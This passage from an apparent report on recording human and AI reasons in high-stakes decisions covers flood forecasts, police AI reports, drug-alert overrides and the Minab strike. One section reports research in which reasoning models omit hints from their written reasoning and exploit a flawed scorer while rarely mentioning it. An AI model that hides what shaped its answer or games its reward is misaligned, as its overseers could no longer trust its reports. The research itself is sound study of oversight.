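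Two recent cases in Arizona show how a court may react to a general disclosure. In one, a state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving in October 2026 and filed a report written with another product, Truleo. The report carried a note that all the facts came from the trooper's own account. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether the software had written the allegations, partly because that original account wasn't included (ABC15, *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, 2026). He found no probable cause and released the man, who was later charged.

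Fenzel then considered a report written with Draft One and rejected a felony charge because the facts in the report didn't support it. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight, because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that the police department involved said it knew of no other commissioner in the county who was raising the issue. This is only one commissioner's view, but an agency can prepare for it with very little effort.

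In the Truleo case, the missing item was an input. A California agency in the same position would have to keep the software's first draft. SB 524's minimum audit trail doesn't include the officer's original account, so the agency could comply with the law and still be unable to give a commissioner like Fenzel what he wanted.

A more detailed disclosure might not help either. The county's prosecutors circulated a draft in which the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" and that the officer provided all the facts. That might be accurate for software that tidies up an officer's notes, but it would be wrong for a Draft One report in which the software took the facts from a recording. An officer who copied the wording without thinking could sign a false statement about how they wrote the report.

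### Citations, attributions and written reasons

Suppose the duty officer's screen also showed the line "River steady, rain easing" at 02:10. The language model wrote it after receiving the forecast and the inputs. The line reads like the reason for the 30%, but a different model calculated that number, and the language model had no access to the calculation. It probably wrote "steady" because the gauge had stopped moving.

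A system can offer several kinds of explanation, and a reviewer has to check each kind differently. The simplest is a source citation, which points to the reading, document or part of a recording that supports a statement. If the summary cites the bridge gauge at 02:05, an investigator can open the saved input and confirm that the reading was 1.82 m. The citation would be correct, but the investigator would need the time of the last change to learn that the value had not changed for two hours and fifteen minutes. A citation also doesn't show that the system relied on the source, since software can look for one after writing the sentence.

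Feature attributions are numbers that divide a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, starts from the model's average forecast and calculates how far each input moved this forecast away from it. If the average is 12%, the result for 02:10 might be:

12 (average) + 25 (rain) − 9 (river level) + 2 (soil) = 30

The −9 shows that the frozen gauge was lowering the forecast. Removing the −9 would give 39%, just under the threshold, but that isn't what the model would have forecast with a working gauge. SHAP compares the frozen reading with typical readings, not with the true level that night. In the earlier example, the model would have given 60% for a rising river, and an investigator could only get that figure by replaying the forecast with the corrected level. The record should include the method and the average it started from, because a different starting point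 would give different numbers.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB also use attributions in their fictional submarine patrol, where the software overlays a heatmap on the image for each possible label. The heatmap for "military" highlights the whaling harpoon. The officer knows what a harpoon is and can therefore see that the software has misread it. Huynh and colleagues note that attributions may inform a data engineer but are unlikely to help a layperson understand how a decision came about. Attributions also leave out events outside the model, such as the change to the gauge filter the day before the flood.

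Many language models now produce a long passage of reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read but the hardest to check, and it may not be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested that assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's stated opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so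 a long explanation is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Some wrote arguments that the wrong answer was right.

A reviewer can work out what such rates would mean for a record. Suppose that an old note reading "low risk tonight" was among the documents the flood system's language model received, and that an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that it influenced the summary. The written reasoning doesn't mention the note. If the model would mention an influence 25% of the time, and would never mention one that had no effect, the chance that the note mattered is now

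(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43%

The silence has moved the estimate from 50% to 43%, which is hardly enough to clear the note.

Those rates come from exam-style questions and two models from early 2025, so nobody should apply them directly to a newer system. A model can also use a hint without writing anything down. When a task needs many steps, the model may have to work through them in its written reasoning, which is then likely to be more informative. A service can measure such rates for its own system by planting a misleading note in some test cases and counting how often the summary changes and how often the reasoning mentions the note. It should repeat the test when the model changes.

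### Filing the system's reasons

The organisation should file a system's stated reasons as system output, like the forecast and the summary, with a label such as "reasons generated by the system, not verified". Axon similarly marks downloaded drafts as AI-generated. The entry should identify what produced the text, which for the flood summary was the language model, not the forecasting model. It should also show whether the text is the full reasoning or a summary, since some providers supply only a summary. The duty officer's and the commander's reasons need separate fields, so that nobody later mistakes the system's text for a person's reasoning.

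A reviewer can then test each stated reason. For "river steady", the saved inputs would show that the recorded level had not changed since 23:50, which is suspicious on a wet night. For "rain easing", the reviewer can rerun the forecasting model with heavier rain and everything else unchanged. If the forecast stays at about 30%, the easing rain probably wasn't the reason for it.

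## Recording the human decision-maker's reasons

An investigator can test the system's stated reasons by rerunning the model, but can't test the duty officer's reasons that way. By September, the officer may have forgotten why they pressed "accept" one night in January. Somebody has to write the reasons down that night, when the control room is busy and nobody knows yet that this decision will matter more than the others.

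### What to put in the entry

UK emergency service commanders can record their reasons in the *Joint Decision Log* (2016), a template from JESIP, the programme that helps police, fire and ambulance services work together. It covers what they know, the risks, the policies that apply, the options open to them, and the decision with its rationale. In the rationale box, commanders record what they think will happen, whether they share an understanding of the situation, and whether the benefit is proportional to the risk. A later box is for the time and result of a review. In *Joint Decision Logging*, its guidance on filling in such logs, JESIP tells staff to record every decision and action with the reasons for it.

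A service that uses an AI system also needs to know how much weight the person gave to the system's advice. The record therefore has six items: the options considered, the facts relied on, the weight given to the advice, any doubts, any dissent, and what would change the decision. The duty officer has four minutes, so the entry has to cover all six in a few words.

Here is a poor entry for 02:14:

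> Reviewed forecast and all available information. Agree with system. No evacuation.

It would fit almost any night of the winter, so it holds no information about this one. A good entry might be:

> I could evacuate, wake only the riverside streets, or wait. I'm waiting because the figure is 30%, under the 40% line, and the screen shows the river is steady. I'm mostly trusting the model and haven't opened the gauge readings. Tom would wake the riverside streets now. I'll reconsider at 35% or if the river level changes.

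That is 40 words, or 53 seconds of typing at 45 words a minute. Each part gives somebody else something to do.

| Part of the rationale | Words in the entry | What a reader can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Options | "evacuate, wake riverside streets only, or wait" | The commander can pick the middle option, which the system's advice didn't mention |
| Facts relied on | "30%, under the 40% line, and screen says river steady" | An investigator can see that "steady" came from the screen and not from someone by the river |
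| Weight given to the advice | "Mostly trusting the model" | The director learns that the officer's acceptance wasn't an independent second opinion |
| Doubts | "Haven't opened gauge readings" | The commander can have someone open them before confirming |
| Dissent | "Tom would wake riverside now" | The commander can ask Tom why |
| What would change the decision | "at 35% or if river moves" | Whoever watches the next forecast knows when to call |

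The officer who wrote this entry hadn't noticed that the gauge was frozen. The entry is still good, because the commander can see from it what nobody has checked while there are six minutes left to check it. An investigator would also want to know about the mistake it contains. The officer planned to reconsider if the river level changed, but the screen couldn't show a change while the gauge was frozen.

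### Before or after seeing the advice

An officer who has just read "30%, no evacuation advised" will easily think of reasons for not evacuating. If the officer writes a rationale only then, nobody can tell whether the advice changed the officer's mind or the officer would have reached the same view alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the same problem in research on AI advice, where counting how often people agree with a system doesn't separate the two cases. Some researchers therefore collect an initial answer and count how often people switch to the AI's. For numerical answers, they use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moved towards the AI's answer as a fraction of the gap between it and the person's initial answer.

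Suppose the officer would have put the chance of a flood at 50%, sees the forecast of 30%, and settles on 35%:

weight of advice = (35 − 50) ÷ (30 − 50) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the forecast, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. If the officer's first estimate had also been 30%, the formula would divide zero by zero and could not measure reliance. But the record would contain two separate estimates that agreed, which is more useful than a measure of reliance.

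Doubts may be the part of the rationale most likely to be lost if recording is delayed. An officer who felt uneasy at 02:09 might truthfully write "no doubts" at 02:14. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants with access to AI advice almost stopped withholding an answer. Advice that conflicted with a person's own tentative view made them more confident, although the conflict should have made them less sure and this advice was usually wrong.

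Asking for a judgement first may also improve the decision. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing because people have to think before they can accept the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) lists it as one way to get users to consider the evidence for themselves, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that efforts by Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance. The same paper notes that most studies of overreliance have used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. A decision to evacuate at 30% has no predetermined right answer, so it's uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over.

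Asking decision-makers for their own estimate before they see the model's has drawbacks. A service can't responsibly withhold a flood forecast from the duty officer until they complete a form. The officer's unaided estimate may also be much worse than the model's, and after writing down 50%, they may feel obliged to defend it.

If the forecasts arrive on a schedule, most of these drawbacks disappear. At 02:05 the officer can type "rain heavy, expect 50%" while waiting for the 02:10 forecast, then add the full entry afterwards. If a forecast arrives unexpectedly, the officer should read it at once and note that they made no estimate beforehand.

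### Whether having to explain makes people more careful

Some organisations hope that requiring a reason will improve the decision as well as the record. The relevant research is on automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking and checking. This bias leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag (errors of omission) and to follow wrong advice (errors of commission). The flood officer may have made an error of omission, since no warning about the gauge appeared and the officer didn't look.

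The best-known result in favour is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* summarises it as showing that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance and the errors that came from accepting a recommendation despite evidence against it. In the 2026 experiment, participants who were paid for accuracy likewise relied on the AI less, overrode it more often, and regained some of their willingness to say "I don't know".

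*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a less encouraging result with professional users. "Glass cockpit" pilots flew simulated scenarios in which they could make automation-related errors, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

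That second finding came from an analysis after the fact, so it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, adds that most accountability research has studied people dealing with other people, so its findings might not apply to people working with machines.

A service shouldn't expect a compulsory reasons box to make anyone more careful. How careful people are probably also depends on what they are accountable for. An officer who expects questions only about procedure can write "under threshold" without opening the gauge readings, but has a reason to open them if they expect questions about accuracy.

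Asking for doubts might reduce over-reliance on the AI more than asking for reasons. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people who saw reasons why an AI's prediction might be wrong over-relied on it less than people who saw the usual supporting reasons. But the system gave participants those reasons, while a tired officer filling in a "doubts" box has to think of their own. A prompt such as "What haven't you checked?" is probably easier to answer usefully than "Any doubts?", which an officer can dismiss with a quick "no".

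### A blank box or a menu

Hospitals have a lot of data on what people write when they overrule a computer. When a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with another the patient takes, prescribing software shows an alert. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, often after giving a reason. Most of this software follows fixed rules and is much simpler than the flood model, but the task of explaining a decision in a box on a screen is the same.

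*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' medical centres. For alerts classed as critical, which made up 72% of the total, doctors had to type a reason in a blank box. They left it empty 53% of the time, possibly because the software accepted a space or the enter key as an answer.

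Two pharmacists then rated whether each reason would help the colleague who had to approve the prescription. A useful reason had to show that the doctor knew about the interaction and had done something to prevent harm. Of the reasons doctors wrote for critical alerts, 43% met this standard, so about 20% of critical overrides (0.47 × 0.43) had a useful reason. One of the most common reasons was that the patient had been taking the combination. This could mean that the patient tolerated both drugs well or that nobody had ever checked, and a pharmacist would have to phone the doctor to find out. Some reasons were sarcastic, according to *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a US government summary of the study.

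Grizzle and colleagues suggested menus as a remedy. Menus prevent typing errors but don't guarantee an explanation. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) studied two Saudi hospitals where doctors chose from a menu and could add free text. Over two and a half years, the doctors overrode 4,231,743 alerts, 95% of those that appeared. They selected no reason for 37.7% of the overrides and "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert, for another 43.3%, a total of 81%. Doctors typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

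These doctors may still have made good decisions. Two clinical pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. A doctor who ordered 9 mg of warfarin by combining tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate-drug alerts for one sensible prescription, and might understandably type "CCCC" in response to the fourth. Reviewers should therefore treat a poor reason as only weak evidence of a poor decision.

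A better menu of reasons can help. In a simulation, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, had 20 prescribers use both an old design with free text and a new one with set reasons. The number of clinically appropriate reasons rose by a median of three with the new design, and prescribers found it more efficient. The researchers also changed the timing and navigation, so the menu may not account for all of the improvement.

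A person can also select an appropriate reason without having it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, providers most often chose "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%). Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. Providers chose "other" 98 times and explained it only 18 times. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, also lists the promise to monitor among the most common reasons. This answer is convenient because it is respectable and nobody can contradict it when it is given. A hospital could check later whether the monitoring took place, which would make the choice much more informative.

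Whoever writes the menu of reasons limits what people can record. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about patients with high blood pressure and kidney disease. Apart from "other", the options were to repeat the measurement, order a different dose, talk to the patient or review the chart. Doctors couldn't select an option to say they thought the advice was wrong. Some said so in the 98 free-text comments, while others wrote that they were leaving the matter to a colleague or that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug.

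Organisations also differ in which reasons they let decision-makers choose from. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different reasons across ten US sites. One site offered three and another offered 100, and many sites included reasons unrelated to drug interactions. Differences between two hospitals' figures might therefore mostly reflect the options each hospital offers.

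The main advantage of codes is that people can count them. A regional director could learn in seconds that officers had marked "not checked" on 200 acceptances this winter. With free text, someone used to have to read every comment, but this may be changing. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to summarise doctors' override comments, and Stanford researchers tried ChatGPT on 778 comments in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*. The quality of a summary still depends on the comments, and a model cannot recover a reason from an entry such as "Gjgfh".

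For the flood service, four or five codes and one short line of text would be sensible. The codes could be "own evidence agrees", "relying on the system", "no time to check", "following an instruction" and "disagree with the system". In the line of text, the officer could write what they haven't checked and what would change their mind, since no fixed list of codes could cover either.

### Only overrides, or agreement too

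In the drug-alert studies, doctors gave reasons only when they went against the software. This takes little effort where people usually accept the advice, and the exceptions are often what developers most want to learn from. But the duty officer accepted the flood forecast, so under this rule the file would contain no reason for leaving 4,000 people in their homes.

The rule also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) algorithm recommends immigration actions to officials. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group fears that officials with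 backlogs and targets will simply approve whatever the system recommends.

In a case before the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office maintains that a member of staff considers each IPIC recommendation, may accept or reject it, and has no targets for doing either. That answers the worry about managers pushing for acceptance, but rejecting a recommendation still takes more work than accepting it. Representatives of people in immigration cases, quoted by Privacy International, say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. Neither side has published figures showing how often officials would have decided differently if accepting and rejecting had taken the same effort.

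Clinicians sometimes accept harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya, where a language model advised clinicians on their notes. The advice was nearly always in line with local guidelines, but the reviewing physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final documentation. A hospital that asked for reasons only when clinicians rejected advice would have no record of why they accepted these 67. People may also examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

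Asking for a reason every time is impractical when there are many decisions. The Saudi doctors overrode about 4,500 alerts a day. At a minute each, explaining them would have taken 75 hours of medical time daily and produced more entries like "CCCC". If the flood system made hourly forecasts for 60 districts over a ten-hour night, the duty officer would have 600 decisions to explain, and typing the reasons would take the whole shift.

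The flood service could ask the officer for a reason whenever the forecast is at least 25%, whichever way the officer decides, and whenever the officer departs from the advice. It could also ask for reasons in a random one in fifty of the remaining cases. If 580 of the 600 forecasts were routine, this would add about 12 entries a night. The random entries matter because a frozen gauge could just as easily have produced a forecast of 5%, which a rule based on the forecast would have missed.

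The wording of the question can also treat agreement and disagreement with the software equally. At Stanford Hospital, a deterioration score above 65 led doctors and nurses to meet, assess the patient and record why the patient was getting worse and what they were doing about it. They had to describe the patient, not justify disagreeing with the software. The flood form could similarly ask "What do you think the river is doing?" If an officer answers "don't know, only have the screen", the commander learns that the officer had no other information about the river.

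### The decision-maker or a note-taker

JESIP's template has one line for the names of the people making the decision and another for the name of the person recording it. In large UK incidents the recorder is often a loggist, who is trained to sit with a commander and write down each decision and the reasons for it as it is made. The commander and loggist usually agree at the start how the commander will signal a decision, because a commander thinking aloud may say "let's evacuate" several times before deciding to do it.

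A loggist lets the commander concentrate on the incident. The loggist can also record things that a commander might leave out, such as Tom's objection or the time between a question and its answer. But a loggist can't record reasons that nobody says aloud. If the commander silently discounts the forecast because the model missed a flood last winter, the log will contain the decision but not the reason. A loggist who doesn't know the system might also shorten "30%, under the line" to "low risk", and the timestamp would make that phrase look official. The commander should therefore read the entry back as soon as things are quieter, and add corrections without removing the original words.

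Most duty officers won't have a loggist at 02:14, but a recording could fill part of the gap. The Manchester Arena Inquiry examined the emergency response to the bombing of May 2017. According to ASIS International, a body for security professionals, it recommended giving commanders devices that record what they say, hear and see, both to share information during an incident and to collect evidence for afterwards. The inquiry's chair, Sir John Saunders, had used this kind of material to reach his findings.

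A recording is good evidence of what was said and when, and nobody has to stop work to make it. But like a loggist's notes, it is weak on reasons that nobody says aloud, and the regional director can't search six hours of audio at 02:45. It works best alongside a written log, so that an investigator who doubts an entry can listen to that minute of the recording. Where there is neither a loggist nor a recorder, the officer's own 40 words have to be enough.

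### Why people stop writing reasons down

Engineers had trouble getting people to record their reasons long before AI advice became common. Researchers have built many tools for capturing design rationale, the record of why somebody designed a thing one way and not another, but have had trouble getting designers to use them. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* explains that the designer already knows why the product works as it does, so writing it down is dull work that benefits people who come later.

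Grudin argued in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* that software for group work fails partly because the people who have to do extra work for it aren't the people who benefit. With a shared record of reasons, the duty officer types the entries, but the commander, the director and the investigator use them. Grizzle and colleagues thought a similar problem might explain their blank boxes, since prescribers may have seen the alert as a personal tool and not as a way to tell the pharmacist anything. Some officers will also fear that somebody will use their words against them.

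Horner and Atwood, in *Design Rationale*, write that nobody can analyse every issue in a design, and that recorded reasons are hard to retrieve and use. If officers see that nobody opens their entries, they will reasonably conclude that they can type a full stop instead of a reason.

Telling staff that records are important probably won't change this, but making the records useful to the people who write them might. The officer has to brief the commander anyway, so the entry can serve as the briefing and go to the commander's screen as soon as the officer finishes it. The words "at 35% or if river moves" could set an alarm, so the officer wouldn't have to watch the forecast. At six in the morning, the same entry could serve as the handover note for the next shift. These uses also give the officer a reason to be specific, because an entry like "will continue to monitor" doesn't include a condition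 that could trigger an alarm.

Grizzle and colleagues proposed another reward for a doctor's good explanation, which is to stop repeating the alert for that patient. A flood service could do this with a gauge warning, but the warning should resume after an hour or so, because a stuck gauge that is harmless at midnight may be dangerous by 02:00. The researchers also wanted feedback built into the alert process. If an officer writes that the bridge gauge often sticks and a technician fixes it the following week, somebody should tell the officer.

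MIT CSAIL also notes that designers who dislike writing about their work are often delighted to explain it to each other, which is a good argument for dictation. At an ordinary speaking rate of around 130 words a minute, the officer could dictate the 40-word entry in less than 20 seconds.

### Reasons that people supply afterwards

A person who writes down their reasons at 07:00 already knows that the district flooded at 05:30, and can get the reasons wrong even if they are honest. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots how they had made their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that hadn't been there. A flood officer might similarly remember checking a row of normal-looking gauges, because a good officer would have checked them.

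Under JESIP's guidance, staff should make an entry at the first reasonable opportunity and briefly explain any delay of more than a few minutes. The form therefore needs separate fields for the time of the decision and the time of writing. The software should fill in the time of writing, because without it a reviewer can't tell when the entry was made. An entry such as "Decided 02:14, written 02:31, was on the phone to the hospital" is acceptable.

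Later accounts are still useful, because an officer who wrote 40 words at 02:14 can probably say much more in an interview the next day, including why the first entry left something out. The service should file the interview as a separate entry and leave the first one unchanged. If the officer says "I looked at the gauges" in the interview, an investigator can check this against the saved list of panels the officer opened.

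Even a reason recorded promptly may not be the real one. An experienced officer can decide in seconds because the night feels like earlier ones, and then type a reason that sounds more acceptable. If the form accepts "gut feeling, similar to last February", officers who decide this way can at least say so honestly. An investigator can do very little with an invented calculation, but can find out what happened last February.

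### Reasons that the software writes

Since typing is a nuisance, a supplier will sooner or later offer to have a language model write the rationale. At 02:14 it might offer this:

> Having considered river levels, forecast rainfall, soil conditions and the vulnerability of residents, I concluded that evacuation would be disproportionate at this time.

The reason written by the software reads better than the officer's own note, but the software had no access to the officer's thinking. If it mentions the residents and the officer signs without having considered them, the file contains a false reason under the officer's name. If the box is left blank, an investigator at least knows that the reason is missing.

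Police reports written with Draft One raise a similar problem. A reviewer can check many of the sentences in them against a recording, but can't check what the officer was thinking that way. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* explores measures of AI influence based on how similar a person's text is to the AI's, but, as with the police drafts, a close match may only mean that the officer agreed with the wording. Telling agreement from reliance is difficult for the same reason, and the remedy is also the same, which is to get something from the person before they see the AI's text.

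The officer could enter "waiting, trusting the model, haven't looked at the gauges", and the software could correct the spelling and prompt for anything missing, such as whether anybody disagreed. The record should keep the officer's original words next to the tidied version. The software can safely fill in the probability, threshold and time itself, since it already has them and none of them is the officer's reason.

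## Linking records across systems, organisations and ranks

Even a perfect note from a duty officer about a stuck gauge won't help a commander who uses a different system and never sees it. Something like this appears to have happened before a missile strike in Iran.

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel launched a war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

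### What officials said about Minab

In June, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry in an article that the Los Angeles Times ran as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). People familiar with the inquiry said an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at a site in Minab that US records listed as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One of them said the analyst made remarks about the changes in 2019. The analyst entered the remarks in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the US uses to develop targets, and nobody passed them on to commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several times in later years without updating the database.

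*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a longer Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, describes how the error entered the targeting software. Officials directly involved in the inquiry said that the old classification went into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and that the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs to help commanders plan and coordinate operations. According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It isn't clear why they expected this.

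A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

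Connecting the analyst's tool to the database might not have saved the school. Staff had several other chances to correct the entry, and commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances apparently separated the school from the base by 2017. Planners were also working very fast. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said Maven had cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. If a connected system had flagged one in ten of those targets as doubtful, and each had taken half an hour to resolve, the checks would have required 50 hours of skilled work in a command whose team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Centcom would also have needed a rule that a target with an unresolved doubt stays off the list.

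The evidence for the different parts of this account varies a lot.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A US strike hit the school | The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe so; the head of Centcom linked the impact to a US attack before the House of Representatives in May |
| The site had visibly changed | Commercial satellite images |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019 in an unconnected tool | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
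| The old classification went into Maven, which recommended the site | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Unnamed officials |
| Palantir wasn't responsible for the data | Palantir; two unnamed people familiar with its contracts say the government has primary responsibility |
| Maven's new checks have caught anomalies | One unnamed person |

Bloomberg's two articles are consistent, but they may share sources, so the second doesn't necessarily confirm the first. Officials who blame a database and a software product may be drawing attention away from people's decisions, while Palantir has an obvious interest in its software not being blamed. None of these accounts describes Maven as ordering the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believes a person made the final decision. A record of Maven's output, and of what each approver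 saw and did, would be much better evidence than these accounts.

The Pentagon probably holds such evidence but hasn't published it. The inquiry's report went to Centcom in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited CNN's finding that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the inquiry's report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 27 November, ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reported that the Pentagon still hadn't disclosed its conclusions.

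### A common format for provenance

To connect records from separate systems, an organisation needs a common way to describe where each item came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards, published one, called PROV, in 2013. Each organisation can keep its own database and export its records in PROV format.

A PROV record describes entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a gauge reading, a forecast or a signed decision. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as when a model runs or an officer reviews a forecast. An agent has some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

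PROV then connects them with named relations. These are the main ones, with examples from the flood case:

| Relation | From → to | Flood example |
|---|---|---|
| used | activity → entity | forecast run → river reading |
| wasGeneratedBy | entity → activity | 30% forecast → forecast run |
| wasDerivedFrom | entity → entity | "low risk" message → 30% forecast |
| wasAssociatedWith | activity → agent | accepting the forecast → duty officer |
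| wasAttributedTo | entity → agent | written rationale → duty officer |
| actedOnBehalfOf | agent → agent | duty officer → flood service |

The arrows point from a result back to its sources because, when the gauge sends a reading at 02:05, nobody knows which decisions will depend on it. By the time the commander confirms at 02:20, the software can record which forecast was on the screen.

A forecast run may use a reading that has no effect on the resulting forecast. A service should therefore record "used" automatically, but add "wasDerivedFrom" only when somebody has reason to think the input affected the output, since an investigator may read "wasDerivedFrom" as a claim about influence.

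### The alarm at 02:17

Suppose the company that maintains the river gauges has its own monitoring system, which tests each gauge overnight. At 02:17 it raises a fault alarm for the gauge by the bridge. The alarm appears on a maintenance desk where nobody starts work until 08:00. Written as a graph, the night's records look like this, with each arrow leading to what the item came from:

```
decision to leave residents at home (02:20)
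  → confirming (incident commander)
  → acceptance (02:14)
  → accepting (duty officer)
  → 30% forecast (02:10)
  → forecast run
  → river reading, 1.82 m (02:05)
  → measuring
  → gauge BRIDGE-2

fault alarm (02:17)
  → overnight test
  → gauge M-0417
```

The flood service calls the gauge BRIDGE-2, after its location, while the maintenance company lists it under the stock number M-0417. Both sets of records are accurate, but nobody can trace the alarm to the decision because nothing links the two names. PROV's alternateOf relation states that two entries describe the same thing, so adding "BRIDGE-2 alternateOf M-0417" would connect the records.

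With that line in place, a query can find every decision that rests on the gauge. In SPARQL, a standard language for searching graphs, it might be:

```
SELECT ?decision ?person ?time WHERE {
  ?decision a :Decision ;
            prov:wasGeneratedBy ?step ;
            (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ ?gauge .
  ?gauge (prov:alternateOf|^prov:alternateOf)* :M-0417 .
  ?step prov:wasAssociatedWith ?person ;
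        prov:endedAtTime ?time .
}
```

The line with the plus sign starts at a decision, steps back to the activity that produced it, then to whatever that activity used, and repeats these steps as many times as needed to reach a gauge. The next line matches the gauge under either name. The last two lines fetch the time and the person responsible, so that somebody can phone that person. A start time of 23:50 would exclude the decisions made before the gauge froze.

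At 02:18 this query would find the duty officer's acceptance and any decisions in neighbouring districts that used the same gauge. It would miss the commander's confirmation, which comes two minutes later. Because a single query misses later decisions, the alarm has to stay attached to the gauge, and the software has to check for open alarms before each decision.

The commander would then have had three minutes' notice of the fault, assuming the two systems' clocks agree. In the earlier calculation, the chance of a flood reached the 40% threshold once the commander put the chance of a hidden rise at one in three. A fault alarm on a rainy night could easily raise the commander's estimate to that level.

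The query will also return decisions that the gauge hardly affected. If twenty districts use the gauge but only two depend on it heavily, eighteen officers will get a warning that matters little to their decisions. If the model can handle a missing input, the service could reduce this problem by rerunning each forecast without the gauge and first contacting the districts whose result crosses the threshold.

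### Provenance in a drone control room

Defence researchers have built something similar for controlling autonomous vehicles. An international research programme developed Allied IMPACT (AIM), an experimental command-and-control system, to show that one operator could supervise more than a dozen different vehicles, whereas traditionally a whole team controlled just one. Steven Wark and colleagues, from Australian and US defence laboratories, describe AIM's provenance system in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, a workshop collection by Madumal, Singh and colleagues (2018).

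The team wanted to solve a problem very close to the one in Minab. AIM combines many reports into one picture, and a change to one report can alter the constraints on the vehicles, the operator's options and the likely results of each. An operator watching a dozen vehicles can't easily work out why one of them suddenly needs a new task. The team built its first version around one use case, in which somebody updates an intelligence report and the system advises the operator to reassess an air vehicle's task.

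AIM's components communicate through a central messaging hub. One component monitors the hub and records what happens as PROV entities, activities and agents. The entities include reports, assessments and tasks, and the agents include people, vehicles and software. The system can use these records to trace which reports led to a task, or to find the tasks that depend on a changed report.

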